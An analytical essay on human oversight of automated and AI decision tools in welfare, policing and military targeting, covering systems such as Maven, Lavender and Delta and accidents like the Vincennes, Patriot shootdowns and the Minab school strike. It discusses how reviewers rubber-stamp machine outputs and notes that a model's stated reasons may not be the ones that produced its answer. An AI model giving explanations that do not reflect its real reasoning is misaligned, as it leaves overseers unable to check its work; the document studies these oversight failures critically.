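Britain has a public register where citizens can look up a tool and researchers can find evidence of how departments expect their staff to use it. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools. A year later there were only 47 records, more than half added in the previous two months, according to Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025). The organisation campaigns against state surveillance, so it has an interest in stressing the gaps, but the count was easy to check.

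One record covers a tool for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. The tool suggests a profile that matches a claim, and a member of staff then reviews the case and decides. In its own risk assessment, the department acknowledges that this review could become less meaningful if staff accept the suggestion without question. This admission is useful, but it is only a prediction. The assessment does not measure how often staff reject a suggestion or how often they should.

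Most explanations of why staff accept wrong suggestions come from psychology and focus on cognitive limitations. *How context matters*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, challenges this focus. It examines how well frontline welfare staff can oversee automated systems, and treats their work setting as part of the explanation.

If the problem is mainly attention, an agency should train its staff and redesign the screen, but if it is mainly working conditions, that training will achieve little until staff have the time, information and permission to disagree. Working conditions explain the famous failures better. A Michigan examiner who understood automation bias would still have had to apply the agency's decision trees, and a Dutch official could not have found out the reason for a score by paying closer attention.

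But psychology may also matter, since the students in Linda Skitka's flight experiment followed most of the wrong prompts even though no manager was counting their refusals. To find out whether psychology or working conditions matter more in its own offices, an agency could halve the caseload of randomly chosen staff and compare how many planted errors they and their colleagues catch.

### Checking an analysis written by AI

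The machine outputs described so far have been short, such as a debt or a score. General-purpose AI, which can attempt almost any task described in ordinary language, also writes the summaries and assessments on which officials base their decisions. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this undermines human oversight, using policing as their main example.

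Relins and Birks write that with a risk score, the machine estimates a probability from data, and a person decides whether it makes sense given information the machine lacks. The Colorado child-protection teams did roughly this when they combined a family's score with a new allegation. An AI that reads a case file and writes an assessment instead does the officer's own job. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the AI's work unnecessary, or work it out, which repeats the AI's work. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency cannot have both the full saving in time and meaningful human review.

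They also doubt that an agency can solve this by reserving careful checks for high-stakes uses. For example, a supervisor may rely on a seemingly harmless summary of an incident report to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety. The officer who approved the summary may not have known that anyone would use it that way.

The argument has force, but it assumes that checking work takes about as much effort as doing it, and checking often takes far less. For example, a police officer might ask for every message on a seized phone that mentions a certain address. Searching 40,000 messages by hand could take weeks, while looking at the 12 that the AI found takes a few minutes.

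Suppose an officer needs a summary of a 300-page file. Reading the file at two minutes a page takes 600 minutes, and writing the summary takes another 60. If an AI instead writes a summary of 20 statements, each with a page reference, the officer can check every statement against its page in 40 minutes, at two minutes each. This saves the officer more than ten hours.

But those 40 minutes of checking would not reveal what the AI left out. If page 212 contains a neighbour's report of a child screaming and the summary never mentions it, none of the 20 references leads there. The only sure way to find such an omission is to read the whole file, which takes 600 minutes, so the AI would save at most one hour. In Skitka's terms, errors of omission take far longer to catch here than errors of commission. It is therefore much safer to rely on an AI's statement that "the mother called the police on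 3 May", which one page can confirm, than on its statement that "there are no earlier reports of violence", which can only be confirmed by reading the whole file.

An agency could reread a random sample of files instead of all of them. Fully rereading one file in 20 adds an average of 30 minutes per file, for a total of 70 minutes instead of 660. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 files a year and the AI leaves out something vital in 20 of them. A sample of 50 files would catch one of these on average. After a year, the agency would have only a very rough estimate of the error rate, and the sampling would not have helped the people in the other 19 files.

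Rereading everything would catch all 20 omissions but take 500 hours for each one. That is probably too long for files on stolen bicycles. It may be justified if each omission could leave a child with a violent parent, but the agency would then lose nearly all the time the AI had saved, as Relins and Birks predict. To decide, the agency would also need to know how often officers miss something when they read the files themselves. Nobody reads 300 pages with the same care throughout, and if officers miss vital facts in 40 files out of 1,000, the AI's 20 would be an improvement.

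Rereading can still improve a decision, as Berger and colleagues found when they combined separate judgments by people and AI. But rereading saves no time, and ministries usually buy AI to save money.

The argument is hardest to answer for conclusions that can't be checked against a page in the file, such as that a father "minimises the risk" to his children. A social worker who has checked each quotation behind that phrase must still form a view of the man to know whether it is fair. Relins and Birks add that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so a persuasive explanation is no substitute for forming that view. They recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there are evaluation methods and findings for the particular tasks. This seems right for assessments of people, but a force could run the necessary tests fairly quickly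 for searches and for statements with page references.

Tests and sampling work only on tools that the organisation knows its staff are using. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Several reported that council staff were secretly putting confidential case notes into ChatGPT and similar tools, and one mentioned more than a thousand users a month on a council's network. The interviews cannot show how many of those users were handling case notes, or how often the answers ended up in a child's file. The councils can't know either, so they can't pick out the AI-written summaries to check.

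## How armed forces use AI in targeting

Outsiders know even less about software in war than about software in welfare offices, because armed forces classify most of the records. Public knowledge comes from officials promoting their systems, companies selling them, researchers with partial access, and journalists whose sources often can't be named. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the public evidence on the United States, Ukraine and Israel. They could not verify the accounts independently and warn that it is hard to tell from outside what part a system played in any one strike.

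### From intelligence to an approved strike

The "kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it and checking the result. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" an object means to confirm its position and status, and to "target" it means to choose the means of attack. The list has no separate step for deciding whether an attack would be lawful or wise. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a version that American soldiers practise, in which they narrow the candidates to lawful targets and then rank those by priority.

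The table combines the two versions and shows how officials, researchers and journalists describe the division of work.

| Step | What software does | What policy leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Marks possible targets in images and video | Checking the marks |
| Locate and follow | Puts data from many sensors on one map | Judging whether the information is good enough |
| Filter and prioritise | Reportedly ranks targets and drafts legal justifications | Applying the law and deciding whether an attack is worthwhile |
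| Choose a weapon | Proposes and ranks the available options | Choosing one |
| Approve and attack | Passes on the order after approval | Approving or refusing |
| Assess the result | Collects and sorts images of the damage | Judging what the strike hit |

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system is American. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East exceeded 4 million hours, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Google worked on the project at first. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter and the company let the contract lapse, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, a platform that now combines the project's work.

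The fullest public description of Palantir's Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. It draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so it relies partly on the seller's own claims. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in data from 179 sources, and the number has grown since. The system displays the data on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that nobody may strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

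A user who selects a target sees which aircraft or other weapons could attack it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen and then watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

Maven therefore gathers and analyses information and makes recommendations, at least about how to attack. Officials insist that it goes no further. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Palantir also says that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, tportal's Croatian account of a Reuters story.

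Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Officers can now ask the system questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official told her that the models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but this is one person's estimate.

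Military Times goes further and reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but it doesn't say how it knows this. If the report is right, the software is now involved in the step that depends most on judgment. A military lawyer who receives a finished justification can check it properly only by redoing the analysis, a problem Relins and Birks described in policing. The Pentagon has set out to replace Claude since its dispute with Anthropic, but that would not remove the problem, because another company's model could draft the same documents.

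### What the throughput figures measure

In the most quoted finding about Maven, Georgetown University researcher Probasco reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, so this is better evidence than a vendor's claims. But the finding compares exercises against practice targets with a real war two decades earlier, and some of the saving in staff may come from better communications rather than AI. Probasco also does not report how often either cell chose the wrong target.

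The Army hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack one. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw much of Maven, said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. That is much easier to achieve, because a machine can produce recommendations without anyone considering them.

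American forces used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. Newsmax cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

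These numbers are consistent with one another, but they measure how many targets were struck, not how many were chosen correctly. "Helped" could mean that Maven found a target or only that it passed on an order. Stanley was promoting military AI at a conference, and the Pentagon and Palantir had earlier declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Another official at the conference said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. So at least half of them had less than nine months' experience with a system whose weaknesses they were supposed to catch.

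Published accuracy figures are older and inconsistent. Whitworth has claimed that the models match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, so these figures may not describe what American forces used in Iran. The drop in bad conditions is still a concern, because analysts who have learned to trust the yellow boxes on clear days may keep trusting them in a dust storm. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it offers no error rates.

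### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that such a system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

A second system, Lavender, reportedly marked people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts of it from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check could not detect when Lavender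 had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an earlier American programme, Skynet, that scored people in Pakistan from their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. It was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

The Israeli military rejected the account of Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about wording, because officers can draw a list of targets from a database. But the two sides contradict each other on whether analysts examined each person. Six officers described similar practices, which is substantial evidence, though outsiders have not seen the records that could confirm it. Dorsey and Bo (2025),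 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, rely on such reporting to argue that Israel's systems became involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could displace meaningful human involvement.

The officers' story puts some of the blame on commanders as well as on hurried reviewers. They said that staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and that commanders then approved its widespread use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. On this account, the commanders knew roughly how often the system was wrong and accepted that rate.

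Officers also told the journalists that the number of people marked depended on the military's threshold for counting someone as a militant. In the benefits office, the threshold for a flag reflected how bad a false accusation was compared with a missed debt. In targeting, a mistaken flag could kill the man and, if the strike hit his home, his family. Longer reviews would have caught some mistakes but would not have changed the threshold or the error rate that commanders had agreed to tolerate.

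### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine built Delta mainly to give scattered units the same picture of the battlefield. The system combines reports from soldiers, drones and other sensors to show enemy and friendly positions on a shared digital map. Like the version of the benefits software that only displays records, the map shows where enemy vehicles are without recommending which to attack.

Besides displaying reports, Delta now analyses video through a module called Vezha. According to the defence ministry, Vezha processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time. Developers trained its recognition software on 5 million labelled frames from military missions, most of which came through Delta. The ministry says such tools can cut the time analysts spend searching images by up to 90 per cent. It also says coordinating fire by hand used to take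 15 to 20 minutes or longer, enough time for a target to move.

The ministry has an interest in advertising its technology, and it doesn't explain how it counted the equipment that Vezha missed. It also doesn't say how often the software mistakes something else for military equipment, an error that matters more to civilians whose vehicles resemble military ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because most are camouflaged. He was discussing semi-autonomous drones, not Vezha, so both figures may be right. He and the ministry both say a person makes the final decision to attack.

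A shared picture also spreads mistakes. If one unit wrongly reports a command post in a school, every unit sees it on the map, and an officer elsewhere may assume the report has been confirmed.

### How long a review can last

An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the true figure only if one decision followed another in a single queue. Armies have many reviewers working at once, so a better estimate is

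average review time = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ cases

Suppose 12 reviewers each spend 600 minutes a day on nothing else, for a total of 7,200 minutes. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| Proposed targets a day | Minutes for each, with one reviewer per target | Minutes for each reviewer, with two per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 36 |
| 300 | 24 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

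The cases in this formula are proposals, not strikes. If reviewers reject half of the proposals, they must examine 2,000 to approve 1,000.

If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the team can do 240 a day. When 1,000 proposals arrive in a day, even conscientious reviewers must leave 760 waiting or hurry through them all. The workload then leads to rubber-stamping, whatever anyone thinks of the machine. The army could avoid this by sending the reviewers fewer targets or by employing 50 of them, each working 600 minutes a day. More staff would not help if one commander had to approve every strike personally, because that commander would have 36 seconds for each.

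At the 20 seconds per name reported for Gaza, twenty officers (again an invented number) working ten hours a day could get through 37,000 names in about a day. At half an hour per name, they would need three months.

Reviews can also start long before an attack. Planners had probably studied many of the Iranian sites struck on the first day well in advance, so 86 seconds may greatly understate the attention those targets received. But an early review can go out of date, as initial accounts of the strike on a school in Minab suggest, and the last check for changes has to happen during the busiest hours of the war.

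### Whether speed removes deliberation

Supporters can fairly argue that much of the time these systems save was never spent deliberating. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the 72-hour cycle in which American staffs plan air strikes. Planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and have often coordinated the target lists in spreadsheets and slides. If two headquarters hold different versions of a file, the mismatch can lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. The two researchers propose software that would schedule strikes much as delivery companies plan routes, cutting the work from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few. Software can collect data and schedule strikes without deciding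 whom to attack.

Slow procedures run by people have also gone badly wrong. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software that compares a proposed target with several sources could catch some such errors, provided at least one source is correct and up to date.

AI may also help commanders foresee harm to civilians. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A model of the grid could estimate how long a strike would cut the power and which hospitals and water pumps would stop. This could fill one of the gaps in existing estimates of civilian harm, since commanders using ordinary methods might know only that a blackout was likely. Geairon warns, however, that the data may not include improvised repairs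 or the informal routes by which people get food and aid, so a precise forecast can also obscure harm.

The main objection is that armies may not spend the saved time on judgment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, warn that when some steps speed up, leaders may allow too little time and too few people for the rest. There are already signs of this. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians by about 90 per cent and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 also leaves fewer people who might notice that a target looks wrong.

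Delay can be useful because circumstances change. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander whom an army could lawfully kill, but who is secretly exploring a ceasefire and is about to disappear. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Faster software can locate the commander but cannot determine how much the talks are worth. An officer with a minute to decide may never learn that the talks exist.

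The essay proposes also using AI to strengthen the review, for instance by having a second system argue against each proposed strike and point out diplomatic risks. This is worth testing, although reading the objections takes time, and a reviewer may trust the second system as uncritically as the first. David Deptula, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction depends on who gives the final approval, so AI would count as support whether the human review took two hours or 20 seconds.

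There is little evidence on how AI targeting has affected civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after American forces began using it there in December 2017. Harm rose, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year and still keeps secret which strikes used the software. The finding is nevertheless a reason not to assume that better detection alone protects civilians.

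Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but someone still had to work out who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

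After strikes in Iraq in 2024, an American official said publicly that Maven had helped find the targets, and the Pentagon eventually admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. The admission does not show whether the software, the intelligence or the choice of weapon was at fault. To learn whether Maven makes such deaths rarer, the Pentagon would have to investigate them thoroughly, which is harder now that it has one person for this work instead of ten.

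## Military accident investigations

After a military disaster, investigators can obtain recordings, logs and testimony that outsiders rarely see. They can compare what a system displayed with what people believed, work out how long those people had to act, and identify the check that failed. The evidence is good for the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and fairly good for the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. It is much weaker for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, because most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from unnamed officials.

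### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighter jets also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down with two missiles, killing around 290 people.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. Aegis also recorded its sensor data and many of the operators' button presses. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

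| | What the captain heard | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only code 6760, in a mode that civilian aircraft also use |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising all the way to 13,500 feet |
| Route | Turning into an attack position | A normal climb inside a civilian air corridor |

The F-14 report began when an operator saw a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft send such codes in reply to radio queries. The operator's indicator did not follow the plane automatically, and he had left it pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds after take-off, so he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the plane on the shared display.

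The crew had already marked the plane "unknown assumed enemy", because standing orders required this for every aircraft coming from Iran. Entering the plane into the system as an F-14 then made one sailor's inference look like information from the ship's computers. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the entry created "a positive, authoritative identification".

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced they are under attack unconsciously make the evidence fit that belief.

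The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show the altitude in real time, but the captain's main air-defence adviser could have read the correct figure at a glance from the console in front of him. He passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

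The captain, William Rogers, had also reorganised the team so that this experienced adviser sat beside him. That left an inexperienced officer as the ship's air-warfare coordinator and, in Crist's view, removed a double check. Another officer stood up and said the plane might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off desks. Even so, he held fire until the plane was well inside 20 miles, the distance at which he had planned to shoot.

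This record shows that Aegis did not identify the plane as a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". In the recent West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write instead that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this output, which would make the disaster a case of algorithm aversion. The study's results with cadets do not depend on this example.

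An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, makes the opposite mistake. It says that Aegis wrongly identified the plane as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much. The system's measurements were accurate, but people misidentified the plane.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, because an attacker could also climb or send a civilian code, and a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

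Crowe had a point about how weak these clues were, but the evidence against the plane was weak too. The plane had not answered the ship's nine warnings, but five of them went out on a military channel, and Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not monitoring the civilian emergency channel that carried the other four. Silence is weak evidence of an attack if an airliner is also likely to stay silent.

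The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same plane. Its crew had an easier task, because the plane was not heading for their ship and they were not in a gunfight, but they reached the right conclusion in the same few minutes. The captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the plane harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims.

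Fogarty worked for Central Command, which was responsible for the operation, and found no negligence by any American. That is a reason to be cautious about his verdict, but there is less reason to doubt his data, which contradict the testimony of the ship's own crew and show how unreliable it was. Several sailors remembered the plane being at 7,800 feet before or during the attack. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the moment the plane fell past that height, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

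### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The crew of the Vincennes put the wrong label on good data, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the wrong label came from the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

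The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its classified review. The system had mistaken one aircraft for a radar-homing missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Crews saw such conclusions displayed as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icons gave them little information for checking whether the computer was right.

Two other safeguards had failed. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received too little information from other air defences, and a crew could be almost alone on the battlefield, with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters. So an operator who doubted an icon might have had no quick way to check it.

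The Army had also trained its operators to trust the software and ran the Patriot system largely automatically. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow. But Patriot crews faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

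*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both allow operators to identify aircraft by hand, let the computer do it, or let the system fire by itself unless a person stops it. The Army and Navy governed these similar systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills rather than practice in using judgment.

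But CSET reports that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. One researcher it quotes calls a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system". This resembles version three of the benefits office example, except that the operator has seconds rather than minutes.

On the Vincennes, the opposite arrangement also failed. The crew assigned the plane's identity themselves, only the captain and one other officer could authorise firing, and the captain turned the key. Giving Patriot's operators more control would have slowed Patriot down, but they would still have needed a working identification system and a link to someone with better information about nearby aircraft.

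Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that explanations of such accidents should start earlier, with how the software was developed. He says American military contractors usually build software in a fixed sequence and let users try it near the end, when changing the design is expensive. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

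Ding's argument also changes how one reads the Navy's finding that Aegis worked as designed, because the design left altitude off the screens that the senior officers were watching. Crowe recommended displaying whether a plane was ascending or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. The design does not excuse the adviser who ignored his console, but it made his mistake easier to make. A better screen would have helped less in Iraq, where the main problems included a wrong classification and missing information.

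### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The mistake behind the strike had been in an American database for years, whereas the one on the Vincennes developed within minutes. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which in September put the toll at more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier said at least 168 people died, according to Military Times.

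In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the strike on an Iranian school and promised to share the truth "when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 21 September the Pentagon had still not released its report, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. The officials described its findings anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew.

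The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the database reportedly still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images suggest that the school had been walled off from the compound, with its own entrances, by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls, and the school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting.

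The wrong classification then went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review such targets. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's report, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high at each stage. The reviewers had no particular reason to suspect this site more than the others.

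Staff also had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets, because negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some of Central Command's staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they did, they had a reason to check less carefully themselves, and nobody was doing the checks they expected of Maven.

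Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed in this case. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

After the strike, Palantir built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This suggests the check was feasible, but it isn't evidence that anyone had promised it earlier.

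According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had fed Maven outdated data they had compiled themselves. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also thought the strike was almost certainly on coordinates that someone had supplied. They are probably right that the error began with information people supplied, but that does not explain why no one caught it. The officials' account of misplaced trust in Maven helps explain this. None of the published evidence shows that software chose to attack a school.

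Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then cut to one person, did not review the site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. The team's reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. They normally include mapping the civilians around a target, but the officials could not say whether this would have revealed the school.

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military site, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, Hindustan Times reports. It examined the Minab strike and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Its findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal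 court applies. The Pentagon declined to comment.

### Many reviewers, one source

| | USS Vincennes | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system displayed | Accurate altitude, with an F-14 label that the crew had added | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | A school classified as a military site |
| What people believed | A fighter was attacking | The classification was right | The site was military, and for some, Maven would flag old data |
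| Time available | Under four minutes | Very little, if the target was a ballistic missile | Days, for more than 1,000 possible targets |
| Check that failed | Reading the altitude on a console | Identifying friendly aircraft by radio | Comparing the record with recent images |

In the Vincennes and Minab cases, several people could have stopped the attack, but their judgments were not really independent. Three other sailors supported the report that the Airbus was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. At Minab, the reviewers apparently started from the same database entry.

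Suppose six people review a target, and each would miss a wrong classification half the time. If their checks are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.5⁶, or one in 64. If all six simply accept the same wrong entry, the error gets through every time. Adding a seventh reviewer therefore helps only if the checks are independent.

An independent check need not take long. An analyst could receive only the coordinates and a recent image, without the database's classification, and write down what is there. If each site took ten minutes, which is a guess, 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, so 20 analysts could finish in a little over eight hours. Some sites would need far longer, and an image cannot reveal a command post inside an ordinary house. But an image might well have shown the football pitch at Minab, and if an analyst had written "school", someone would have had to explain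 the discrepancy with the database.

### Errors that nobody counts

These investigations show how failures happen, but not how often. Patriot has the best figures, and even its error rate varies widely depending on what the errors are measured against. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft among 11 engagements if the other nine were missiles. Measured against coalition flights, the same two errors come to about one in 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the rate at about one in a million or lower.

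All three figures can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,500 to one. Patriot could have engaged all nine missiles and been correct in 95 per cent of its engagements only if it shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 87,000 sorties. The benefits office had the same problem with rare overpayments, but a false flag by Patriot could kill a crew.

There is less data on the other two cases. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, and American warships left nearly all of them alone, but few came as close to a battle as Flight 655. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many of the other first-day targets in Iran had wrong records, because an outdated entry for an empty warehouse would attract little attention. Nor has anyone published how many wrong targets Maven or its users removed before the attack. The errors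 that people missed cannot show whether the system made targeting safer or more dangerous without a count of the errors they caught.

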